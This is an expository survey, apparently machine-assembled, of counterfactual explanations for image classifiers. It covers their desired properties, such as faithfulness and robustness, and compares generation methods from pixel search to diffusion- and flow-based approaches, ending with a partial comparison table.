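# Faithfulness and robustness of counterfactual explanations for image classifiers

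## What a counterfactual explanation of an image decision is

A counterfactual explanation of an image decision is an altered version of the image that the classifier labels differently, used to explain its decision on the original. For example, if a program labels a portrait "not smiling", a counterfactual might be the same portrait with the corners of the mouth raised, which the program labels "smiling". The difference between the two pictures should show what the decision depended on. However, the change may not be what the classifier really responds to, and the explanation may no longer hold when the picture, the classifier or the method changes slightly.

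### From pixels to a decision

An image classifier is a function from pixels to scores, one for each class. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual two stages of a classifier. An encoder first turns the pixels into a shorter list of numbers, the features z. For each class, a final layer then multiplies the features by a set of learned weights W and adds a constant b. The softmax function turns the results into positive scores that sum to one, and the class with the highest score is the decision.

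The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. The boundary between classes s and t lies where their scores are equal, that is, where (Wₜ − Wₛ)·z + (bₜ − bₛ) = 0. This is a flat surface in feature space, but the encoder is highly nonlinear, so the same boundary can bend and fold in pixel space. A counterfactual is a point on the far side of the boundary, usually close to it, and the class it should receive there is called the target class.

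### The 2017 proposal

The formulation that most later work builds on comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, a paper about what people could learn from automated decisions without seeing the inside of the model. Its standard example is a refused loan: the applicant earned £30,000, and with £45,000 would have received the loan. Many such statements are true of any refusal, so the authors look for one that changes the applicant's data as little as possible. They search for the input x′ that solves

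min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the counterfactual, f is the trained model with fixed weights, and y′ is the target output for x′. The first term is a prediction loss, which shrinks to zero as the model's output approaches y′. The second term, d, measures how far x′ is from x. The number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In practice, the search solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until it finds a sufficiently close solution. This is the same kind of optimisation used to train a network, but it adjusts the input instead of the weights.

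For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest a weighted sum over the features k:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical distance of its values from their median across the data. Dividing by it makes a change of the same size count less in a feature that varies a lot between people than in one that hardly varies. Summing absolute differences, rather than squared ones, also favours solutions that change only a few features.

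The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactual the search finds, even when the network stays the same. In one experiment, a small network predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. Under a plain squared distance, the search assigned students a "race" of 0.3 or −0.4, although the data contained only 0 and 1. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, the search moved one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Rescaling each feature by its spread reduced that figure to 2.9.

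Later papers use a more general objective. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which any differentiable loss can replace the squared difference. In this version, λ multiplies the distance instead of the loss, so a large λ now favours counterfactuals close to the original input.

### Why images are harder than loan files

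A loan file might have twenty named features, so an applicant can easily understand a counterfactual such as "Income: £45,000 instead of £30,000". The 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image are meaningful only as patterns across thousands of pixels. The green value of the pixel in row 90, column 112 may belong to a lip in one portrait and a curtain in the next, so a list of changed pixel values would explain nothing. The counterfactual therefore has to be a picture, and the viewer has to work out what changed.

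Pixel distance is also a poor measure of how different two images look. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and turning a closed mouth into a smile changes a patch of 40 by 20 pixels by 0.3 in each of the three colours. The absolute differences add up to 720. Shifting every value in a 224 by 224 image by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, gives a total of about 590, though nobody would notice the change. The invisible change therefore counts as smaller than the smile, and under squared distance it counts as far smaller. A search that looks only for a different decision at the smallest distance is therefore likely to return faint noise. Such images are adversarial examples, inputs changed too slightly for people to see a relevant difference but enough to change the model's decision.

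Wachter and colleagues wrote that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a "possible world" as to be close to the original. They also wrote that more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals to explain decisions about images.

### Six properties

Researchers judge counterfactual images by several properties, and the names vary between papers.

*Validity* means that the classifier assigns the altered image to the target class. If the target is "smiling" and the classifier still labels the edited portrait "not smiling", the counterfactual is invalid, even if people see a smile. The flip rate is the share of counterfactuals in a set that are valid.

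*Proximity* is how close the altered image is to the original under a stated distance measure. A photograph of a different person smiling would be valid but far from the original. Hair, pose and background would also differ, so the viewer could not tell which difference changed the classifier's decision.

*Plausibility* is whether the altered image looks like a real image of its kind. Realistic images occupy only a small region of the space of all possible pixel arrays, called the data manifold, and a plausible counterfactual stays in it. A chest X-ray with a cloudy patch in one lung and intact ribs around it is plausible, but the same X-ray covered in coloured speckle is not. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a plausible counterfactual as a draw from the true distribution of images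 in the target class. Adversarial examples are the standard example of implausible counterfactuals. They often satisfy both validity and proximity, as *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) points out.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately the change shown reflects what the classifier responds to. If a smile classifier has learned to detect a watermark that accompanied smiling faces in its training data, a faithful counterfactual alters the watermark. Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness by analogy with plausibility, replacing the true distribution of target-class images with the one the classifier has implicitly learned. They estimate this learned distribution by generating images to which the classifier gives high target-class scores. Many papers call faithfulness "fidelity", but Altmeyer and colleagues reserve that word for agreement with the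 model's prediction. Every valid counterfactual has this agreement by construction, so it does not distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

*Robustness* means that a counterfactual keeps its target class under a new model or after a small change to the altered image. Suppose a clinic's classifier labels an altered photograph of a mole "benign". If the counterfactual is robust, the label stays the same when the clinic retrains the classifier on another month of patients or someone saves the photograph as a compressed file. Jiang and colleagues give a loan example in which a bank tells an applicant to earn £55,000, then still refuses the loan when the applicant earns £55,100. The applicant may well wonder whether the advice ever described the model.

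An explanation method is *stable* if it gives nearly identical explanations for nearly identical inputs. For example, two video frames of the same face, a fraction of a second apart, might both be classified as "not smiling". If the counterfactual for one frame lifts the mouth and the counterfactual for the other lightens the eyes, the method is unstable on this face, even though both counterfactuals may be valid. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) calls this property robustness and measures it as the expected distance between the counterfactual of an input and the counterfactual of a slightly perturbed copy.

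### A realistic image can still misreport the model

A counterfactual can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Altmeyer and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and used three methods to turn the same 9 into a 7. The classifier gave all three resulting images a very high probability of being a 7, but the images looked different. The 2017 method returned an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9. A second method, which searches for inputs that the classifier labels with high confidence, returned something resembling an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, searches only among images that a separate generative model, trained to make realistic images, can produce. Its result looked much more like a 7.

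The classifier accepted all three pictures as sevens, so it does not need a well-formed 7 to give that answer. Most people would pick the third picture as the explanation, but its shape may owe more to the generative model than to the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection for medical scans, arguing that when one black box produces the explanation of another, it is hard to tell which of them a given change comes from.

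Realistic edits can also change several features at once. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, discuss a blond-hair classifier whose training data linked blond hair with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Some methods produce counterfactuals that change both hair colour and apparent gender. The decision flips and the portrait is believable, but a viewer cannot tell whether the classifier responded to the hair, the apparent gender or both.

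Better image quality does not fix a subtler failure. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that classifiers have small local irregularities even among realistic images. A search for the nearest realistic image across the boundary may find one of these irregularities. The result is valid, close and plausible, but reveals little about how the classifier behaves on other faces. They conclude that a poor-looking image that correctly reveals the features in use is worth more than a beautiful one that does not. That seems right for anyone who wants to understand the model, though it leaves open how a viewer can recognise the correct image.

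The term "false counterfactual" can be misleading. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show two counterfactuals for the change from "not smiling" to "smiling". One reshapes the mouth, and the other leaves the face unchanged but makes a watermark more opaque. They call the second one "false" because the person is still not smiling, but it is the more faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on the watermark. Such a watermark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

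### Who receives the explanation

How much each property matters depends on the audience. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) group the audiences of explanations by their knowledge and goals, and three of these groups matter most for counterfactual images.

Developers know the technology well but the subject matter less well, and they want to find and repair faults. They can treat a counterfactual as a lead to investigate. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) reports that browsing its own method's counterfactuals revealed a frown in many changes from "young" to "old". A follow-up test showed that a frown alone could change the decision. An occasional misleading image only wastes some of a developer's time, because the next experiment will expose it.

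Auditors check a system for fairness, reliability and compliance, often without having built it. They need faithfulness most, and plausibility may not matter to them at all. Kelly and colleagues argue this for brain scans. If a small alteration that looks nothing like a tumour changes the classifier's output from "no tumour" to "tumour", the auditor needs to see that exact alteration, and a method restricted to realistic tumours would hide it. Auditors also need many images, because a single counterfactual cannot rule out that a decision depends on a feature. Wachter and colleagues note that a counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the decision depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

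Affected people, such as patients or applicants, typically know little about the model and often little about the medicine or the lending rules. Wachter and colleagues say an explanation could help these people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result. Affected people usually see one image, about their own case, and cannot run a second test. A misleading picture therefore does them more harm than it does a developer, and they are also the most likely to accept a realistic picture without question.

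Doctors and other professionals who act on a classifier's output are another group, expert in the subject but not in the model. One explanation format is unlikely to suit everyone. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality and accountability regulators and auditors require can conflict with the simplicity end users want.

### Why a changed picture is not advice

Recourse is a change that an affected person can make to obtain a different decision. Even for loan applications, a counterfactual does not directly supply recourse, because it describes an end state but not the actions that lead to it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and $25,000 in the bank, facing a rule that requires salary plus five times the balance to reach $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or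 a balance of $30,000. But if people in this applicant's position save 30% of what they earn, a raise to $85,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which together reach the threshold. The salary counterfactual overstates the raise the applicant needs because it leaves out the effect of salary on savings.

The gap between a counterfactual and useful advice is wider for images, because people do not directly set pixel values. An altered chest X-ray may show a lung that the classifier would have labelled healthy, but it does not show what the patient could do, such as take a drug or have a further test. A patient with pneumonia wants to recover, so a "healthy" classification is useful only if the lung is in fact healthy. A counterfactual image of a face can also fail as advice when it shows a younger person or a different bone structure.

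Sometimes the person does control what the camera records. If an online identity check rejects a photograph and the counterfactual shows the same face without glare on the glasses, the applicant can take another picture. Someone still has to work out from the counterfactual what to change. Removing the glare will help only if it caused the rejection and the same classifier, or one that behaves like it, judges the new picture.

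## How counterfactual images are generated

Most methods build on the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and differ in how they keep it from returning noise too faint to see. Many add a second model to keep the image realistic. That model can add features of its own, so for each method it is important to know which parts of the result come from the classifier and which come from elsewhere.

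### Searching among the pixels

The simplest method adjusts the pixel values directly. It computes the gradient of the target-class probability, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the probability rises as that value increases. The search then moves all the values a small step in this direction and repeats:

x ← x + η · ∇ₓ log p(y′ | x)

Here p(y′ | x) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class y′, and η is the step size. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) defines the counterfactual as the image with the highest target-class probability within a preset distance ε of the original. Apart from ε and the distance measure, only the classifier determines how the image changes.

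Following the gradient of an ordinary classifier soon makes the target-class probability very high, but the picture shows only high-frequency noise. *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the fact that the classifier's training images all lie on the data manifold. Training therefore determines how the output changes along the manifold but leaves the output almost arbitrary in directions that lead away from it. Far more directions lead away from the manifold than along it, and the gradient mostly points away.

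Adversarial training changes this. For each training image x with label y, it searches within a small distance ε for the version z that the network f classifies worst, then adjusts the network to classify that version correctly:

min over f of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε of L(y, f(z)) ]

E is the average over the training set and L is the classification loss. After such training, small changes to the image hardly affect the output, so the search has to make larger ones to reach the target class. Augustin and colleagues show that visible features of the target class then appear in the image.

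This robustness lowers accuracy on unchanged images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an ordinary network classified 96.2% of test images correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker could move each image by a distance of 0.5. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, that is about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. An adversarially trained network classified 70.4% correctly under attack, but 90.8% of unchanged images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy on unchanged images fell from 81.5% to 70.6%. RATIO, the training method the paper proposes, also teaches the network to stay unsure around images from outside the task. One version recovered part of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 93.5% on unchanged images and 70.5% under attack.

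Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, applied pixel search to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that the distance measure affects where the changes appear. They used the family of distances

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

When the size of the change is measured by its l_p norm with p = 2, many tiny changes add little to the norm, so the search alters the background as well as the object. With p = 1, the search concentrates the change in a few pixels, which take on unnatural colours. The chosen value, p = 1.5, keeps most of the change on the object.

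No efficient method exists for moving a point back inside the limit when p = 1.5, so they developed a search that never leaves it. At each step, it finds the allowed image s that lies furthest in the direction of the gradient, and moves part of the way there:

x ← (1 − γ) · x + γ · s

The new image is a weighted average of two allowed images, so it is also allowed. The fraction γ shrinks as the search goes on.

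One study used no generative model, so that its counterfactual images would reflect only the classifier's behaviour. The images for the class "granny smith" revealed that the classifier associated watermarks with these apples, which the study traced to a bias in the training photographs. A generative model might have removed the watermarks from the counterfactuals.

Pixel search works only on adversarially robust classifiers, and the robust ImageNet network in these experiments classified just 57.5% of test images correctly. A clinic with an ordinary classifier could train a robust copy and generate counterfactual images from that, but the images would explain the copy rather than the clinic's original classifier.

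### Searching in a latent space

Another way to avoid noise is to search only among images that a generative model can produce. Such a model includes a function g that turns a latent code z, which is a list of numbers, into an image. In an autoencoder, one network compresses an image into a code and a second network rebuilds the image from it. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones. A GAN usually has no encoder, so the method must first search for a code whose image resembles the original.

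The search then changes the code instead of the pixels. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, give the general objective:

min over z′ of  L_class(f(g(z′)), y′) + λ · L_dist(g(z), g(z′))

This is the same trade-off between prediction loss and distance as before, with the distance measured from the image that the original code z produces. REVISE, which produced the most convincing 7 in the digit example above, works this way.

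Dombrowski and colleagues use a normalizing flow for g. This is an invertible network, so every image has exactly one code, and converting an image into its code and back loses nothing. Mathematicians call a smooth, smoothly invertible map of this kind a diffeomorphism, hence the name "diffeomorphic counterfactuals". The method computes z = g⁻¹(x) and repeats

z ← z + η · ∂p(y′ | g(z)) / ∂z

until the target-class probability passes a chosen threshold. If it has not done so after a set number of steps, the method returns nothing.

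The chain rule shows how this differs from pixel search. A small step in z changes the image by approximately

η · J Jᵀ · ∇ₓ p(y′ | x)

The gradient at the end comes from the classifier and is the one that pixel search follows. The matrix J comes entirely from the generative model and contains the derivatives of g, which describe how the image changes with each latent coordinate. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that, for a well-trained flow, this change of coordinates shrinks the part of the gradient that leads off the data manifold.

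The same matrix, J Jᵀ, can also hide features from the explanation or add them to it. If the classifier responds to a faint sensor pattern that the generative model cannot produce, the matrix removes that pattern along with the noise. If one latent coordinate changes both hair colour and makeup, a step towards blond hair may add makeup even if makeup does not affect the classifier's output.

Flows are hard to scale to large images, so Dombrowski and colleagues also offer an approximate version with GANs and autoencoders. These models lose some information, so the reconstructed image can differ from the original photograph even before the search changes anything. A viewer comparing the counterfactual with the photograph then sees reconstruction errors mixed in with the changes made by the search.

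Cao and colleagues identify two other weaknesses. Ordinary latent codes mix class features with other features, such as a digit's identity with its handwriting style, so changing one often changes the other. When there are many classes, the path to the target class can also be long and pass through the regions of other classes, and the gradient may vanish before the search reaches the target.

Conditional generators avoid the search. They receive the classifier's output as an input during training, so changing that input from "not smiling" to "smiling" produces the counterfactual in one step. However, each new classifier needs its own generator. The generator also learns what images with a given label usually look like, which can include features that the classifier does not use.

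### Noising and denoising

Since 2022, most new methods have used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Training starts from a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

As the noise level t rises from 0 to its maximum T, aₜ falls from 1 to almost 0, so x_T is practically pure noise. A network receives xₜ and t and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise. At each level, it uses the predicted noise to calculate a mean μ(xₜ) and a covariance Σ(xₜ), then draws a slightly cleaner image x₍ₜ₋₁₎ from the normal distribution they define.

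A counterfactual method usually starts from the original image and adds only some of the noise. This erases fine detail but leaves the pose and layout, and denoising then fills in new detail. To steer the result towards the target class, the method can shift the mean at every step:

μ(xₜ) + Σ(xₜ) · ∇ log p(y′ | xₜ)

This technique, classifier guidance, needs a classifier that works on noisy images. An ordinary classifier is trained on clean ones, so its gradients on xₜ are of little use. Retraining it on noisy images would produce a different classifier from the one being explained. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) observe in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* that earlier methods dealt with poor gradients through either heavy computation or an additional, adversarially robust model. DiME takes the first approach and DVCE the second.

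### DiME: applying the classifier to clean images

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME, which they describe as the first use of diffusion models for counterfactuals. At each noise level, DiME runs the denoising all the way to a clean image x̂ₜ and applies the classifier to that. It then computes the loss

L = λ_c · L_class(x̂ₜ, y′) + λ_p · L_perc(x̂ₜ, x)

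The first term pushes towards the target class. The second is a perceptual loss, which compares x̂ₜ with the original x on visual features instead of single pixels. DiME draws the next image from the normal distribution with mean

μ(xₜ) − Σ(xₜ) · ∇L

and covariance Σ(xₜ).

The gradient ∇L has to describe how the loss depends on the noisy image xₜ, but the loss uses the clean image x̂ₜ. Computing the exact gradient through all the denoising steps between them would take too much memory. The authors instead rearrange the mixing formula into x̂ₜ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε) / √aₜ. With ε held fixed, x̂ₜ changes by 1/√aₜ for each unit of change in xₜ, so

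∇L ≈ (1/√aₜ) · ∇L with respect to x̂ₜ

This approximation ignores the way the denoising network itself reacts to a change in xₜ.

For portraits from CelebA, a set of 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, DiME adds noise for 60 of 200 steps. It must then denoise from each of these 60 noise levels to a clean image, which takes around 1,800 denoising steps per counterfactual according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*. DiME tries λ_c = 8, then 10, then 15, and reports failure if none changes the classifier's decision.

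The classifier being explained is the only source of information about the target class, because the diffusion model was trained without class labels. But the diffusion model redraws all the detail that the noise erased, including detail unrelated to the decision. Denoising is also random, so two runs on the same photograph can give different pictures. Jeanneret and colleagues see this variety as an advantage, since a decision can have several explanations. However, if a person receives only one picture, chance partly determines which explanation they see.

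### DVCE: borrowing a robust classifier's gradient

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, avoid the repeated runs. Their method, DVCE, estimates the clean image in one step from the noise that the network predicts, ε̂:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ε̂) / √aₜ

Even on this cleaner estimate, the gradient of an ordinary classifier was too noisy. Guiding the diffusion with an ordinary ImageNet classifier alone hardly changed the images, although it could change the classifier's decision.

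DVCE therefore adds an adversarially robust classifier. Let v be the gradient of the explained classifier and w the gradient of the robust one, both for the target class. DVCE projects w, the robust gradient, onto a cone of directions within 30 degrees of v, the explained classifier's gradient. If w already lies inside the cone, DVCE uses it unchanged. If it lies outside, the projection has the direction

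u = cos 30° · v/‖v‖ + sin 30° · w⊥/‖w⊥‖

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v. Since 30 degrees is less than 90, a small step along u still raises the explained classifier's target-class probability.

The method then rescales the projected gradient to length 1, giving g_proj, and combines it with a term that keeps the picture close to the original:

g = 0.1 · g_proj − 0.15 · ∇d/‖∇d‖

The distance d is the sum of absolute pixel differences. DVCE shifts the mean μ(xₜ) of each denoising step by Σ(xₜ) · ‖μ(xₜ)‖ · g. Scaling by the length of μ lets the same two weights work across images and classifiers. Denoising starts at half the maximum noise, step 100 of 200.

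Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, object that the robust model can obscure what the explained classifier contributes, and that the robust gradient dominates when the two gradients differ strongly. In the formula, however, the explained classifier's direction has the larger weight outside the cone, 0.87 compared with 0.5 for the robust classifier's. These weights may be the wrong measure, because the explained classifier's gradient produced almost no visible change by itself. Much of what a viewer sees therefore probably comes from the robust classifier and the diffusion model.

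Augustin and colleagues made counterfactuals for three ordinary ImageNet classifiers and found that, for the classes "church" and "stupa", all three seemed to rely mainly on the shape of roofs and towers. They generated all three sets of images with the same robust classifier and the same diffusion model, which may account for some of the agreement.

### ACE: filtering an attack

ACE, the method in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, returns to pixel search but places a diffusion model in front of the classifier. The filter F adds a little noise to an image and removes it again. This strips out the fine patterns on which adversarial examples depend. ACE searches for the image x′ that solves

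min over x′ of  L_class(F(x′), y′) + λ · d(x′, x)

The method uses a standard adversarial attack with 50 steps, and each step passes the classifier's gradient back through the whole filter. This is feasible only because the filter is short, using 5 of 50 noise steps for CelebA portraits. The method leaves the classifier's weights unchanged and doesn't require a robust classifier.

The filter can itself alter the picture. The authors note that denoising may change a person's hairstyle when the target is a smile. ACE therefore has a second stage. It compares the result with the original and marks the areas that changed most with a mask m, equal to 1 where changes may stay and 0 elsewhere. It then adds noise again and denoises the picture, but before each step it replaces everything outside the mask with an equally noisy copy of the original:

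xₜ ← m · xₜ + (1 − m) · xₜ(original)

The final image is identical to the original outside the mask. Inside the mask, the diffusion model redraws the content without further guidance from the classifier, so the final image must be checked again to confirm that the classifier assigns it the target class. The mask depends on how much each area changed, whatever the cause. If the filter changed the hair a lot, the hair may fall inside the mask and stay changed.

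### Fixing the region in advance

ACE chooses which regions of the image may change after a first round of editing, whereas some newer methods choose them beforehand. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with a photograph of a jay, edited to make a classifier label it "bulbul", another bird. An earlier method changed the head, the feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so the viewer could not tell which change mattered. Edits restricted to the head changed the classifier's decision, as did edits restricted to the body.

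RCSB treats the task as filling in a missing part of the picture. It uses a Schrödinger bridge, a relative of diffusion models that learns to go directly from a picture with a hole to a complete one. The intermediate pictures keep everything outside the hole, so they look more like real photographs than pure noise does. At each step, RCSB estimates the finished picture, as DVCE does, and follows the gradient of the classifier being explained on that estimate. In a test that turned zebras into sorrel horses, using this estimate reduced the Fréchet inception distance, a measure of realism where lower is better, from 46.4 to 27.5. RCSB also smooths the gradient over successive steps and starts with some of the original content in the hole, which preserves more of the animal.

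A user can draw the region by hand. Otherwise, RCSB computes how much each pixel contributed to the original decision, adds up the contributions in small square cells, and selects the cells with the highest totals.

The two images differ only in the edited region, so any change in the prediction must come from the edit. The paper's claim that the new prediction certainly rests on that region is true only in this sense. The comparison doesn't show which feature within the region caused the change. A new bird's head can have a different beak, crest and colour all at once, and the model that fills in the region may have added some of these only because they look natural together.

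Luu and colleagues also fix the region first, using a heat map of the areas that support the original class. They compute the classifier's gradient and set it to zero outside the region. They prove that this masked gradient stays within 90 degrees of the full one, so small steps along it still move the image towards the target class. Their method doesn't need a robust classifier, but it gives the diffusion model a text description of the target class. In their example, an Egyptian cat becomes a Persian cat with longer, fluffier fur. The text alone could produce such fur, even if the classifier doesn't use fur to identify the class.

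### Moving between classes with flow matching

The methods above need gradients from the explained classifier, except for conditional generators, which need its outputs during training. Cao and colleagues designed LeapFactual to work with labels alone, so that it could even explain the decisions of human annotators. It uses flow matching, which trains a network v to move points from one distribution to another. The training procedure draws random noise z₀ and the latent code z₁ of an image that the classifier assigns to class c. It then picks a point z near the straight line between them, a fraction t of the way from z₀ to z₁, and trains v(t, z, c) to output the direction z₁ − z₀.

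After training, the method changes an image in "leaps", each consisting of a lift and a landing. The lift follows v backwards from t = 1 to t = 0 with the current class as input, which removes information about that class. The landing follows v forwards from t = 0 to t = 1 with the target class as input, which adds information about the target class. Multiplying v by a step size below 1 makes each leap partial, so the image changes gradually. The classifier labels the image after every leap.

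An experiment to show that labels suffice used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in place of a human sorting faces into "smiling" and "not smiling". The flow network was trained on 20,000 generated faces with CLIP's labels. The classifier influences the result only through such labels. The network learns what "smiling" looks like from all the faces with that label, so if most of them also wore makeup, the leap could add makeup.

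LeapFactual can also continue after the classifier's decision has changed, with a landing slightly stronger than the lift. LeapFactual recommends this because the boundary a classifier has learned may differ from the true one, and a digit just past the learned boundary may be labelled 6 without looking like a 6. The extra leaps produce a better 6, but they also hide that the classifier accepted a poor one, which an auditor would want to know. *CounterFlow* (2026) also uses flow matching conditioned on the target class.

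*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates counterfactual images from data alone, without a classifier. The method uses scans of healthy people and of patients to learn which features the two groups share and which are specific to each, then swaps only the specific ones. He and Gori present its lower sensitivity to classifier biases as a strength. This is a strength for learning how a disease looks, but the images are uninformative as explanations of a particular classifier's decision, because they would be the same for every classifier.

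### Editing the classifier's own features

Mirror-CFE, the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, stays closer to the classifier. As described earlier, the final layer separates two classes with a flat boundary in feature space. Write w = Wₜ − Wₛ and b = bₜ − bₛ for the differences in weights and constants between target class t and original class s. For an image with features zₛ, Mirror-CFE computes

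z_k = zₛ − 2k · (w · zₛ + b) / ‖w‖² · w

(The paper's equation omits one division by ‖w‖ that the geometry requires.) The point lies on the boundary at k = 0.5 and reaches the mirror image of zₛ on the other side at k = 1. If the classifier chooses only between the two classes and gives the target a probability of 0.1 at zₛ, it gives 0.5 on the boundary and 0.9 at the mirror image. Any k above 0.5 and up to 1 gives a counterfactual, and the images from a series of k values can be played as an animation of the change.

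Everything so far comes from the classifier, but z_k is a list of features, and a generator must turn it into a picture. The generator is trained to produce pictures that look real and from which the classifier's encoder recovers the intended features. When training also penalised the pixel distance to the original, the generator began to encode those features in invisible noise instead of visible changes. A "triangulation loss" therefore replaced this penalty. It takes the distance from the counterfactual to a real target-class image and the distance from the original to the counterfactual, and keeps their ratio roughly the same in pixels as in features.

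An encoder discards much of the information in an image, so many different images can have almost the same features. The generator and its training images determine which of these the viewer sees. Mirror-CFE therefore identifies the change in the classifier's features exactly, but the generated image is only one possible rendering of that change.

### Steering with named concepts

C-VCE, from *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, places a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young", inside the denoising network. The network learns from labelled images to predict these concepts and to use them when it removes noise. To make a counterfactual, the user switches a concept, for example "smiling" from 0 to 1. The method then predicts the noise twice, once with the new concept values c′ and once with the values that the network infers itself, and exaggerates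 the difference:

ε̂ = (1 + ω) · ε̂(c′) − ω · ε̂(inferred)

A separate classifier supplies a gradient on the estimated clean image, and C-VCE turns that gradient into a mask. The edit follows the concept inside the mask, while the rest of the picture stays close to the original. C-VCE mostly uses ω = 3.

The separate classifier thus helps determine where the picture changes, while the concept layer determines what changes. That layer reflects correlations in its training data. Bearded women are rare in CelebA, and when the target was a beard on a woman's face, C-VCE obtained the target class in only 1.27% of cases. A latent-space version of DVCE did so in 74.83%, though its pictures had visible artefacts. The C-VCE paper regards the low rate as respect for the data, but it is a serious limitation for an explanation, because a beard classifier may respond to facial hair on any face and C-VCE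 would fail to show this for women.

### Editing with labels only

Owners of commercial classifiers often give outsiders no access to gradients or features. TIME, the method in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2024), needs only images and the classifier's predictions. It learns new text codes for Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. These codes represent the structure of the image and each class, and TIME uses them to edit the image.

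*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) criticises edits like these as too scattered to interpret, and plans every edit as the insertion, deletion or replacement of a named object. For a street scene that a classifier labels "stop", it finds the most similar scene labelled "move" and compares the lists of objects in the two. It weights each replacement by the length of the shortest path between the two objects' names in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. A standard matching algorithm then finds the set of edits with the lowest total weight that turns one list into the other. Users can rule out impossible edits by giving them infinite weight.

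V-CECE makes the edits one at a time. A vision-language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, determines where a new object belongs or what would be visible behind a deleted one. Two other models locate and outline the object, and Stable Diffusion repaints the area. After each edit, V-CECE checks the classifier's label and stops if it has changed. The language model can choose the order of edits for the scene, or the order can follow a ranking of the edits that most often separate the two classes.

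Spanos and colleagues prove that the set of edits is minimal and argue that applying all the edits must change the class. The argument holds if the list of objects determines the classifier's decision. But a repainted picture can contain all the right objects and still differ from the real "move" scene in lighting, layout or texture, so the classifier may not change its label. To allow for this, the method stops when no edits remain, even if the label has not changed.

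V-CECE does not train Stable Diffusion on the classifier's data, because the model could then learn the classifier's biases and make the edits succeed too easily. V-CECE still warns that diffusion models can mislead. If a method adds a blob that resembles a bus and the label changes, the classifier may have recognised a bus or just reacted to the new pattern of pixels. V-CECE names every edit clearly, but the same doubt applies when it repaints an image.

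### Access, auxiliary models and added features

| Family | What it needs from the explained classifier | Auxiliary models | Where unused features can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel search | Gradients; the classifier must be adversarially robust | None | Hardly anywhere, unless a robust copy replaces the real classifier |
| Latent search | Gradients | GAN, autoencoder or normalizing flow | When the original is rebuilt, and when one latent coordinate changes several features |
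| Conditional generators | Outputs during training | A generator for each classifier | When the generator draws what is typical of the label |
| DiME | Gradients on clean images | Diffusion model, perceptual loss | When denoising redraws erased detail |
| DVCE | Gradients on estimated clean images | Diffusion model, robust classifier | In the robust classifier's share of the gradient, and in denoising |
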